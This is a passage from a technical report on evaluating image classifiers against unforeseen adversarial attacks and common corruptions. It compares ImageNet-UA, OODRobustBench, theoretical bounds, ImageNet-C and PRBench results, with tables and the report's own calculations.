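| L2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | −0.2 |

AutoAttack remains slightly better than the ensemble at the standard L-infinity perturbation size, where it has been used most. But under L2, the ensemble lowered one ImageNet model's accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. Even a standard attack can therefore miss several percentage points of errors on an established threat model.

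The same paper ranks defences by the area under their curves and includes L0 attacks, which limit how many pixels change. The MSD network of Maini and colleagues, trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, came second of 20 CIFAR-10 defences under L0 and beat one of the two networks trained on L0. This held-out result is encouraging, though L0 and L1 attacks both favour a few large changes.

Neither project covers attacks outside the Lp family. Scionis and colleagues write that semantic, patch and gradient-free attacks could be added to the pool. Combining different distortions takes some care, because the smallest successful warp and the smallest successful fog are not measured in the same unit. Evaluators could instead build a separate ensemble for each distortion, for example by running several search methods on Elastic. This would show how close the original Elastic attack comes to the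 best known result.

Both projects also measure optimality only against the attacks they include. If every attack in a pool relies on gradients and a defence masks those gradients, all the attacks may fail and still look close to optimal.

### Checks for a held-out attack

Evaluators can test most new attacks with a few experiments that take little compute. They should run these experiments separately for each model, since an average over models can hide a model on which the attack's search is stuck.

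- Increase the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and make sure that the steps are large enough to cross the whole allowed range.
- Raise the distortion size. If the perturbation sets are nested, accuracy should not rise, and a nearly flat curve like DINOv2's calls for another search method.
- Restart from several random points and count an image as broken if any run succeeds. Attacks such as Kaleidoscope need the same polygons in every restart, because drawing new ones changes the perturbation set as well as the starting point.
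- Try at least two loss functions, including one that uses the differences between raw class scores, and a method that adjusts its own step size.
- Compare the attack with random search and with a method that needs no gradients.
- For a random defence, average the gradient over more runs until accuracy stops changing. Where the attack uses an approximate gradient, compare it with the exact one on a few images.
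- Ask someone else to implement the attack independently, and compare the results on the same model.

Another test is whether an attack with full access to a model does better than one that reuses images made to fool a different model, as it should. The core ImageNet-UA attacks pass this test on all four networks for which Kang and colleagues report transfer results. For example, a small ViT averaged 6.5% accuracy when the attacks targeted it directly and 53% to 60% on images made for the other three networks.

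This test catches only severe failures. L-infinity perturbations made for the other networks left that ViT with at least 66.9% accuracy. If they transferred as poorly to DINOv2, the PGD attack that left it with 15.3% accuracy would have passed easily, even though DINOv2 could also be made to misclassify every remaining image.

When a stronger search lowers one model's score, evaluators should run it on the other models too. Correcting only the score that looked suspicious would bias the comparison in favor of the models tested with the weaker attack.

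## Whether results on old attacks predict results on new ones

A held-out test predicts robustness to future attacks only if models that resist today's attacks also resist later ones. The 2019 UAR study concluded that robustness from L2 training carries over to other attacks better than robustness from L-infinity training. In 2023, Kang and colleagues added attacks that were not in the 2019 suite, so their results offer a rough check of that conclusion.

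### The 2019 conclusion on the 2023 attacks

The table splits the eight core attacks of ImageNet-UA into four from the 2019 suite (JPEG, Elastic, Snow and Gabor) and four new ones (Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope and Pixel). It gives each model's average accuracy in percent on each group, with its rank in brackets. The averages were calculated for this report from the published accuracies.

| Model | 2019 types | New types |
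|---|---|---|
| ViT-base, L-infinity | 31.4 (1) | 20.3 (3) |
| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity | 26.5 (2) | 18.3 (5) |
| DINOv2 | 25.3 (3) | 30.2 (1) |
| ResNet-50, L2 | 17.4 (4) | 10.4 (8) |
| Swin-base | 16.9 (5) | 13.4 (6) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 16.6 (6) | 21.9 (2) |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 16.4 (7) | 19.0 (4) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity | 8.9 (8) | 11.1 (7) |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 6.0 (9) | 6.2 (9) |
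| ResNet-50 | 1.4 (10) | 1.8 (10) |

The L2-trained ResNet-50 outscores the L-infinity-trained one by 17.4 to 8.9 on the 2019 attack types but scores lower on the new ones, 10.4 to 11.1. At face value, the advantage of L2 training was limited to the attack types that had suggested it.

The evidence is too thin for a firm conclusion. Almost all of the lead on the 2019 types comes from JPEG, where the L-infinity network's 6.9% is doubtful. Without JPEG, the averages are 9.9 and 9.5. On the new types, the L2 network is 4.5 points ahead on Pixel but behind on Wood (4.5 points), Glitch (2.2) and Kaleidoscope (0.4), so the averages differ by less than one point. Four tosses of a fair coin give at most one head 31% of the time, so leading on only one of four attacks could easily be chance. The comparison also covers only two networks, each trained at a single attack size.

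The tests with the 2019 attack types have also changed. The dataset now has ten times as many classes, and the Elastic attack limits the L2 norm of its variables instead of the size of each shift. Still, results on the new attacks alone would have given no reason to prefer L2 training.

The CIFAR-10 results are also mixed. L2 training at size 1 had a UA2 of 45.8, compared with 41.5 for L-infinity training at 8/255. When Kang and colleagues halved these sizes and trained on a much larger set of generated images, L2 training scored 51.2 and L-infinity training 51.5. In both comparisons, the network with the lower clean accuracy had the higher UA2, so the strength of the training attack may matter more here than the norm. In the 2025 experiments by Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, L-infinity training scored slightly higher. All these scores are averages over the eight attacks, so they do not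 separate the 2019 types from the new ones.

Across all ten models, rankings on the old attacks predict rankings on the new ones fairly well. Of the 45 pairs of models, 34 have the same order in both groups (Kendall's τ = 0.51). But most of this agreement comes from pairs that include one of the three models that score lowest on the 2019 types. Among the other seven, 10 of the 21 pairs swap, about as many as expected by chance, so results on the older attacks barely helped predict which strong model would do best on the new ones.

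Clean accuracy, which requires no attack, predicts the order on the new types nearly as well. It orders 32 pairs correctly and 12 incorrectly, with one tie. Any claim that held-out attacks have predictive value should therefore include a comparison with clean accuracy.

The choice of models may also weaken the correlation between the two groups. Kang and colleagues included several of the ten models for their good overall results, and a model that does badly on one half of the attacks can only have good overall results if it does well on the other half.

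### OODRobustBench: predictions across 706 models

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined the same question with far more models. They compared each model's accuracy under a known attack, usually the one used in its training, with its accuracy under six others. Of their 706 models, 396 were trained on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks at 8/255, 239 on CIFAR-10 against L2 attacks at 0.5, and 56 on ImageNet against L-infinity attacks at 4/255. The remaining 15 used other defences. Of the 706, 187 were published models, and Li and colleagues trained the rest, using 20 network designs. They dropped models whose clean and robust accuracy added up to less than 110%, which left 557.

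For the CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training, the six test attacks are:

- L-infinity at 12/255, a larger version of the training attack
- L2 at 0.5
- the warping attack StAdv at 0.05
- the recolouring attack ReColorAdv at 0.06
- the two LPIPS attacks, PPGD and LPA, at 0.5

Li and colleagues tested the other two groups against L-infinity attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 1 and the same four non-Lp attacks. For the Lp attacks, they used MM5, a search about 32 times faster than AutoAttack. On public RobustBench models, robust accuracy under MM5 differed from robust accuracy under AutoAttack by an average of 0.16 points.

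They then fitted a straight line to each group of models,

$$r_{\text{new}} = a + b\,r_{\text{known}},$$

where both values are robust accuracies in percent. R² is the share of the variation in r_new that the line explains. An R² of 1 would mean that the known attack predicts the new one perfectly, and an R² of 0 that it gives no linear information about it.

How well accuracy on an old attack predicts accuracy on a new one depends heavily on the type of attack. Between two Lp attacks, R² is above 0.7 in every group, and it is higher for a larger attack in the same norm than for a different norm. Lp accuracy also predicts accuracy under recolouring well. It predicts accuracy under PPGD, LPA and StAdv only weakly, and for CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training, R² is close to zero on both LPA and StAdv. A developer who raises L-infinity accuracy can therefore expect some gain against a new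 Lp attack but cannot count on any against a new warping attack.

### The projected ceiling

Li and colleagues extended each line to a hypothetical model with 100% accuracy on the known attack. The result, a + 100b, is their estimate of the highest robustness to unseen attacks that current methods could reach. Over the six attacks, the estimate averages 52% for CIFAR-10 with L-infinity training, 35% for CIFAR-10 with L2 training and 52% for ImageNet.

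For the first group, the published deviations of individual models from the line imply that b is about 0.47 and a is about 4.8. A model that is ten points more accurate on the training attack is therefore, on average, less than five points more accurate on the unseen attacks.

The ceiling is a projection, not a mathematical limit. The best CIFAR-10 model in this group has 70.7% accuracy on the known attack, so the line extends almost 30 points beyond any model that Li and colleagues tested. The six-attack average also includes attacks on which R² is near zero. For those attacks, the line mostly reflects how current models perform and is weak evidence of how a model with perfect accuracy on the known attack would perform.

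Some defences are already far from the line. The table compares their average accuracy over the six attacks with the accuracy the reconstructed line predicts. The predictions are this report's own calculations, and all figures are in percent.

| Defence | Accuracy on L-infinity at 8/255 | Predicted average | Actual average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L-infinity training, ResNet-18 | 49.4 | 27.9 | 27.9 | 0.0 |
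| Hypersphere embedding | 53.8 | 30.0 | 46.2 | +16.2 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 69.5 | 37.3 | 46.7 | +9.4 |
| PAT-AlexNet | 28.6 | 18.2 | 43.3 | +25.1 |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 29.4 | 18.6 | 47.8 | +29.2 |
| Training on composite attacks (GAT-f) | 38.7 | 22.9 | 15.5 | −7.4 |

Hypersphere embedding, which normalises the features and weights of a network's last layer, ranked 70th on the known attack but third in the benchmark's combined ranking for unseen attacks and shifted data. Hypersphere embedding and adaptive smoothing, a method that combines two networks, come within six points of the supposed ceiling, although neither is close to perfect on the known attack.

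These exceptions need checking with stronger searches. MM5 slightly overestimated the L-infinity robustness of another positive outlier, MMA training, so Li and colleagues switched to a stronger version of the attack for that model. They took the settings for the four non-Lp attacks from earlier studies. If those settings work better against ordinary adversarially trained networks than against unusual ones, some of the apparent gains may come from attacks missing adversarial examples that exist. The two PAT results have a different problem, because PAT trains on an LPIPS attack and two of the six test attacks are also LPIPS attacks.

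### Why a new kind of defence may not follow the trend

A correlation between accuracy on old attacks and accuracy on new ones depends on how the models compared differ from one another. Most of the networks in OODRobustBench were trained on Lp attacks and differ mainly in design, size, data and training settings. Some of these differences, such as more training data, can raise accuracy under many attacks and so produce a correlation. A defence that works by another mechanism can raise accuracy under one set of attacks without raising it under the other.

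Kang and colleagues found that Lp robustness correlates with UA2 among the adversarially trained networks in ImageNet-UA, but L-infinity accuracy is useless for predicting the UA2 of the standard models. Five of the six models without adversarial training in the main results have L-infinity accuracy between 0 and 0.5%, yet their UA2 scores range from 1.6 to 19.2. The sixth, DINOv2, has the highest UA2 and also has no real L-infinity robustness.

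Even among similar models, a change that improves accuracy on the known attack may barely improve it on unseen ones. Li and colleagues compared three WideResNets trained by the same method. Increasing the model size from 36 to 415 million parameters raised accuracy on the known attack from 60.9% to 64.8%, but average accuracy on the unseen attacks rose only from 33.6% to 33.9%. The fitted line predicts a gain of about 1.8 points on the unseen attacks.

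The correlations also depend on which models are included. As Li and colleagues removed more of the weaker CIFAR-10 models with L-infinity training, R² fell for recolouring and for attacks in a different norm. A growing share of the remaining models came from published work, which uses a wider range of training methods. Variety in network design seemed to matter less than variety in training. Among the models with L2 training, removing weak ones raised R² for most attacks, because the published models and the ones Li and colleagues trained followed different linear trends.

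Models that depart from a trend may be rare as well as valuable. *Models Out of Line* (2022) studied a related trend, between clean accuracy on familiar images and on images from a different source, and described models that break it as "exceedingly rare". A high R² can therefore coexist with badly wrong predictions for a few defences, and those defences are often the most important ones to identify with a benchmark for unforeseen attacks.

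### A bound on the loss under an unforeseen attack

Theory can also be used to predict results on new attacks, from a property of the network instead of a trend across networks. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) call the threat model used in training the source, S, and the one the attacker uses the target, T. For each image x, S(x) and T(x) are the perturbation sets, which both include x itself. An attack is unforeseen if T(x) contains everything in S(x) and more. A new type of distortion fits this definition if the attacker can choose between it and the old one.

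If T(x) lies entirely inside S(x), a low worst-case loss on the source guarantees a low one on the target. An unforeseen attack has no such guarantee, so Dai and colleagues look for a limit on how much higher the target loss can be. They split the network into a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final part g, which turns these numbers into class scores. The variation of h over a threat model N is

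$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

This is the greatest distance between the features of any two allowed versions of an image, averaged over images. Their main result is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where L_T and L_S are the average worst-case losses under each threat model. The constant σ limits how much g can magnify a difference in features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with the class scores.

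A short argument shows why the bound holds:

1. For one image, take the version in T(x) with the highest loss and compare it with the unaltered image.
2. Both are in T(x), so their features are no further apart than the maximum in the definition of V.
3. The final part of the network and the loss turn this distance into a difference in loss of at most ρσ times as much.
4. The unaltered image is also in S(x), so the worst-case source loss is at least as high as the loss on it. The gap between the two worst-case losses is therefore no larger than the limit in step 3.
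5. Averaging over images gives the bound.

The difficulty is that a designer who does not know T cannot measure V(h,T). Dai and colleagues therefore introduce an expansion function s, which converts variation over the source into an upper limit on variation over the target:

$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big).$$

The function must increase with its input, never give less than its input, approach zero as its input does, and work for every feature extractor under consideration. If such a function exists, reducing variation over the known attack also lowers the upper bound on the loss under the unknown one.

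An expansion function does not always exist. For example, if S contains only the unaltered image, the source variation is zero for every network and gives no information about larger changes. Dai and colleagues prove that a linear expansion function exists between an Lp attack and its union with another Lp attack when the features are a linear function of the pixels and the ratio of that function's largest to smallest stretching factor is limited. For neural networks, they have measurements but no proof. They evaluated 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks for each source attack and could draw a fairly shallow line above all the measured variations. These measurements cover only L-infinity and L2 attacks, and the 315 versions come from only 15 networks.

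### When the bound is informative

Suppose the features are the network's raw class scores, so that σ is 1, and the loss is cross-entropy, for which ρ is √2. If the target attack allows a variation of 3, the loss can rise by up to 4.2. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a loss of only 2.3, so the bound doesn't rule out complete failure. The bound is useful only when the target variation is small. With a variation of 0.2, the loss could rise by at most 0.28, so a network with a low source loss would also have a fairly low target loss.

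Low variation is not enough without low source loss. A network that gives the same output for every image has zero variation and no gap between source and target loss, but it is useless as a classifier. The expansion function is also unknown for an attack that nobody has written, so the bound cannot be calculated in advance. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may predict loss on unforeseen attacks poorly.

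The theory has been more useful for designing defences. Variation regularisation adds the variation over the training attack to the training loss. The table shows its effect on CIFAR-10 networks, in percent. The StAdv column counts images that the network classifies correctly under both the training attack and StAdv, and the last column counts those it also classifies correctly under recolouring and larger Lp attacks.

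| Network and training attack | Regularised | Clean | Training attack | With StAdv | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, L2 | no | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-18, L2 | yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | no | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-18, L-infinity | yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | no | 85.9 | 49.9 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
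| WideResNet-28-10, L-infinity | yes | 72.7 | 49.9 | 25.3 | 14.7 |

The two WideResNets have the same accuracy under the attack they trained on, but one correctly classifies about eleven times as many images under a warping attack. This difference could not have been predicted from results on the known attack alone. The model that better withstands warping is 13 points less accurate on clean images, which Dai and colleagues suspect is because smoother decision boundaries fit some images less well.

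The same experiments may explain why recolouring follows L-infinity accuracy in OODRobustBench. Dai and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks against L-infinity, and each network's accuracy against the L-infinity and recolouring attacks combined was the same, to two decimal places, as its accuracy against L-infinity alone. Recolouring broke almost no images that the L-infinity attack had not already broken, so it was hardly a new threat to these networks.

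Variation regularisation has also been partly tested on later attacks. In 2022, it raised PAT's accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8% and its union accuracy over four other attacks from 27.8% to 28.8%. It also raised PAT's UA2 on the 2023 attacks by about 3 points, although half of those attack types already existed in 2019.

### Testing prediction directly

All this evidence was a by-product of studies with other aims. The six attacks in OODRobustBench are also older than many of its models, so designers could have known about them. A direct test would fix the models first and obtain the attacks afterwards:

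1. Collect models that use many different kinds of defence, and freeze their weights.
2. Measure each model on existing attacks, and publish a predicted ranking and predicted accuracies for attacks to come.
3. Commission new attacks from several independent teams who have not seen these results. The teams tune their searches on other models and confirm that people still recognise the altered images.
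4. Run every new attack on every frozen model, and check each result with a stronger search.
5. Compare the predictions with the new results, and with predictions from clean accuracy alone.

The teams in step 3 should not choose attacks for their success against the frozen models. If they did, the new attacks would no longer resemble a random draw, and the test would measure how well the models resist a targeted effort. Targeted attacks are also worth commissioning, but evaluators should analyse them separately.

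The test would need many attacks as well as many models. On the four new ImageNet-UA types, the difference between the two ResNet-50s has a standard deviation of 3.8 points across attacks. If other new attacks vary as much, evaluators would need almost 60 of them to distinguish a one-point average lead from zero with 95% confidence. The same formula gives four or five attacks for a four-point lead, but an estimate of the spread from so few attacks would be very uncertain.

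Parts of this design already exist. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to run adaptive attacks on the models in RobustBench. The models are already fixed when a new attack arrives, but the attack must stay within the leaderboard's threat model. It therefore tests whether the models withstand a new way of searching for adversarial examples, not whether their robustness transfers to a new type of distortion. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition for attacks without the usual limits, which is one way to obtain new attacks.

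The contest proposed in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) is closer still. Models must decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle, and may abstain when unsure. They must correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images, which prevents them from abstaining on everything. Defenders publish their code and weights, and attackers may submit any image. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees on the label and the model confidently gives the other one. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize money.

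Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two that change pixels and one that moves or rotates the image. They expected many defences to do well on these three and fail on others, so they wanted an open contest afterwards. The 2018 paper sets out the rules but reports no results from the open contest.

The contest would test individual defences hard, but it would not measure well how results on old attacks predict results on new ones. A single confident mistake breaks a defence, so two models with very different error rates could both count as broken. Attackers may also concentrate on the defences with the most prize money. Organisers could test prediction by running every successful attack method on all the frozen models, including those it was not written for, and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the warm-up.

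## Common corruptions and held-out attacks

Commissioning new attacks is expensive, so many papers test robustness to unknown attacks by measuring accuracy on common corruptions, which are random image damage such as noise, blur and snow. This test needs no gradients or search. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced the standard version, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They state that it measures common corruptions, "not worst-case adversarial perturbations", but later papers have used corruption accuracy as evidence of robustness to unseen threats.

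### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet test images, each at five severities. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10.

For each corruption c, the corruption error compares a network's error rates E at the five severities s with those of AlexNet:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=100\cdot\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\tfrac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

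A lower mCE is better, and AlexNet scores 100. If a network's error rates on fog add up to 230 points and AlexNet's to 395, the network's corruption error on fog is 58. UAR is also a ratio of sums, but its reference models trained on the attack being evaluated. AlexNet did not train on the corruptions, so mCE does not show how well a model that had trained on them could do.

A network that often fails on clean images will have a high mean corruption error (mCE), even if the corruptions lower its accuracy only slightly. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), the first version of the ImageNet-C paper, therefore also defines a relative corruption error, which subtracts each network's error on clean images from its error on corrupted ones.

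Small differences in how the ImageNet-C images are prepared can change a model's score. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested one network on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory and 10% on the published files, which had also gone through JPEG compression. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) also mentions slightly different ways of preparing ImageNet-C, so results from different papers may not be comparable.

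### Corruption error and UA2 on six models

In an appendix to the 2023 ImageNet-UA paper, Kang and colleagues list the mean corruption error (mCE) of six ResNet-50 networks next to two versions of UA2, the mean accuracy over eight core attacks. One version uses random settings for each distortion, and the other optimises them with PGD as usual. The training methods include DeepAugment, an augmentation method, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels.

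| Training | mCE (lower is better) | UA2, unoptimised | UA2, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| L2, 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. If d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two lists and n is the number of models, it equals

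$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Ranking every column from its lowest value gives the following correlations with mCE, calculated for this report:

$$\text{unoptimised: } 1-\frac{6\cdot 66}{210}=-0.89,\qquad \text{optimised: } 1-\frac{6\cdot 12}{210}=+0.66.$$

Lower mCE is better, so the negative value means that networks with better corruption robustness also did better under the unoptimised attacks, and the positive value means that they tended to do worse under the optimised ones. A developer who chose the network with the lowest mCE from these six would have got 3.0% accuracy under optimised attacks, when another network had 13.9%.

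The two adversarially trained networks account for most of the second result. Without them, the correlation between mCE and optimised UA2 is −0.20, and the four remaining scores are all below 5%. Even with all six models, chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.66 in either direction about 18% of the time. The table therefore shows that a model with a better mCE can be less robust to attacks, but not that this is generally true.

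According to the paper's main text, ImageNet-C performance correlates with performance against the unoptimised attacks, but according to the table's caption, it correlates with performance against the optimised ones. The numbers match the main text, so the caption should probably read "non-optimised".

Clean accuracy explains part of the agreement between mCE and the unoptimised attacks. The L2-trained network classifies 56.1% of clean images correctly and the plain network 76.1%. Random distortions lower the L2 network's accuracy by 12.9 points and the plain network's by 20.9, so the L2 network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy and the plain network 73%. Adversarial training made the network worse at recognising photographs in general without making it more sensitive to these random distortions.

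### Typical damage and worst-case damage

A random distortion tests a typical member of a perturbation set, while an optimised attack searches for the worst. For any image x and perturbation set Δ,

$$\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\in\Delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

The left side is the worst case that robust accuracy measures, and the right side is the share of random changes the model withstands. In the side experiment by Kang and colleagues on 1,000 images, a plain ResNet-50 was 75.2% accurate on clean images, 74.3% with random JPEG perturbations and 0% with optimised ones.

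Ford and colleagues explain how such a large gap can arise. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and that an evaluator adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. This part has standard deviation σ however many pixels the image has. If the noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, the distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

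$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the typical length of the whole noise vector is 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.54. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change more than 20 times smaller than the noise that the classifier withstands 99% of the time.

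Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that most of the images they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks lay close to this prediction. They also used a theorem that, for any classifier, the median distance from a noisy version of an image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). To raise that limit to 0.5, the usual L2 attack size on CIFAR-10, a classifier would need an error rate of about 3 in 10 million under noise with σ = 0.1. A test on 10,000 noisy images could not measure a rate that low.

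A model can therefore be accurate under noise and still have no robustness to attacks. A model that is robust to every change in a perturbation set is also robust to random changes from that set, but most common corruptions lie far outside the Lp sets used in training, so experiments are needed to find out whether adversarial training helps against fog or blur.

### What the studies of 2019 to 2021 found

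Ford and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on corrupted images. Its average accuracy was higher than an ordinary network's, with large gains on noise and blur. On the most severe loss of contrast, however, its accuracy was 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network, and it also did much worse on severe fog. A network trained with Gaussian noise had a similar average accuracy and the same two weaknesses.

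Whether adversarial training improves accuracy on common corruptions depends on the size of the training attack. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks of different sizes. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with standard training, 82.7% with training at 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. Larger training attacks reduced clean accuracy, and corruption accuracy fell with it. Several earlier studies that found no benefit from adversarial training had used published models without adjusting the attack size.

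The gain was much smaller on larger images. On ImageNet-100, corruption accuracy rose from 47.5% to 47.7% with L-infinity training and to 48.4% with L2 training, even though Kireev and colleagues searched for the best perturbation size in each case.

Their results also show that a network can gain as much accuracy from random noise as from adversarial training. On CIFAR-10-C, the best network adversarially trained with L2 perturbations had 83.4% accuracy. Adding Gaussian noise to every training image gave 80.5%, because the network adapted to that exact noise level and did worse at lower noise levels. Adding noise to only half the images gave 85.0%, higher than adversarial training, though the test corruptions include Gaussian noise.

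Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes, such as birds and fish, and repeated the experiments with ResNet-50. Their attacks were FGSM, PGD and versions of both that target the class with the lowest predicted probability.

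Laugros and colleagues chose ten common perturbations by testing which ones overlap. A network trained with Gaussian noise kept 98% of its clean accuracy under salt-and-pepper noise, compared with 79% for an ordinary network, so they included only one kind of noise. They included only one kind of blur for the same reason. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur but no rotations, shifts or occlusions, all of which they included.

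These design choices may explain some of the disagreement with Ford and colleagues. Adversarial training helps most with noise and blur, which make up almost half of ImageNet-C but only two of the ten perturbations Laugros and colleagues use. They also divide accuracy under a perturbation by clean accuracy, which removes most of the penalty that adversarially trained networks receive under mCE. Still, one dataset with five classes is limited evidence that adversarial robustness and robustness to common perturbations are independent.

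Researchers also disagreed about whether corruptions can expose a false defence. Ford and colleagues tested several defences that had appeared robust only because of masked gradients, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. They proposed noise as a quick check on new defences. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence already defeated by attackers still gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, so a defence can pass a corruption test without being robust to attacks. A robust defence can also fail the test. Ford and colleagues report one such exception, an MNIST network that resisted small attacks without improving under noise.

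### PRBench: the same comparison with more models

More recent evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 models on seven datasets. It measures probabilistic robustness, the probability that a model still gives the correct label after a random perturbation δ:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

Here γ limits the size of the perturbation, and the benchmark averages PR over the test images that the model classifies correctly without perturbation. The table gives results, in percent, for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with uniform random noise. The last two columns, calculated for this report, are PR multiplied by clean accuracy, which estimates the share of all noisy test images that each network classifies correctly.

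| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.12 | All images, γ = 0.03 | All images, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 47.1 | 92.6 | 44.6 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0.0 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 93.3 | 66.4 |
| CVaR | 89.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 68.3 | 88.7 | 61.4 |
| PGD | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 | 83.5 | 79.5 |
| AT-PR | 86.4 | 44.0 | 99.7 | 95.5 | 86.1 | 82.4 |

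Training with random noise raised robustness to noise but left accuracy under AutoAttack at zero, while training with PGD raised both. CVaR, which trains on the highest losses among several random perturbations, had 33.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.0% under an attack with a different loss, so testing with PGD alone would have overstated its robustness. AT-PR uses PGD to look for regions where every nearby image causes an error, and it takes more than five times as long as ordinary PGD training.

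Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for special training against random noise, because adversarial training already provides robustness to it. That depends on the size of the noise and on how errors on clean images are counted. At γ = 0.03, the noise-trained network correctly classifies about 93% of all noisy images, and the PGD-trained network about 84%. The PGD-trained network does better only under heavier noise. PRBench draws its perturbations from simple noise distributions, so its results do not show whether adversarial training helps with fog or loss of contrast.

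### Corruption accuracy as evidence about unseen threats

In *Generalist++* (2025), Wang and colleagues conclude from corruption accuracy that combining more networks improves robustness to "previously unseen threats". They tested their method, which averages the weights of several networks, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity and on three similar datasets, and they describe the results as resistance to "OOD attacks" (attacks unlike the training data). The table gives their ResNet-18 results in percent.

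| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, L-infinity | AutoAttack, L2 | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary L-infinity training | 84.3 | 44.4 | 57.0 | 75.2 |
| MSD | 82.9 | 46.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 |
| Generalist, L-infinity and L2 | 86.9 | 46.2 | 65.1 | 76.4 |
| Generalist, clean and L-infinity | 89.1 | 46.1 | 58.1 | 77.7 |
| Generalist, all three | 88.0 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 77.8 |

The three-network version has the highest corruption accuracy. Adding a network trained on clean images raised corruption accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered accuracy under the L-infinity and L2 attacks by 3.0 and 1.7 points. The number of networks probably doesn't explain the gain, because the two-network version with clean training does almost as well on CIFAR-10-C. Better recognition of ordinary images would explain both results.

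Across the 12 competing methods in the same experiment, the rank correlation between CIFAR-10-C accuracy and the average of the two AutoAttack results is −0.07. MSD has the best average under attack and the second-worst corruption accuracy, but its corruption result may be faulty. On CIFAR-10-P, a set of image sequences with gradual changes, ordinary L-infinity training loses only about 1 point from its clean accuracy, while MSD loses 35. Two other multi-norm methods have similarly large losses, possibly because of a mistake in preparing the images for these networks. Without these three methods, the correlation is 0.28, lower than the 0.58 between corruption accuracy and clean accuracy. Adding the three Generalist versions, which do well on both tests, raises the 0.28 to 0.68, so the correlation depends heavily on which methods the comparison includes.

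The corruption results are good evidence that the method copes better with noise, blur and bad weather, which matters for an outdoor camera, but weak evidence about how it handles an attacker who can search for the most damaging snowfall. Wang and colleagues use only Lp attacks in their main experiments, so a test with the Elastic or Snow attack would be more relevant to their claim.

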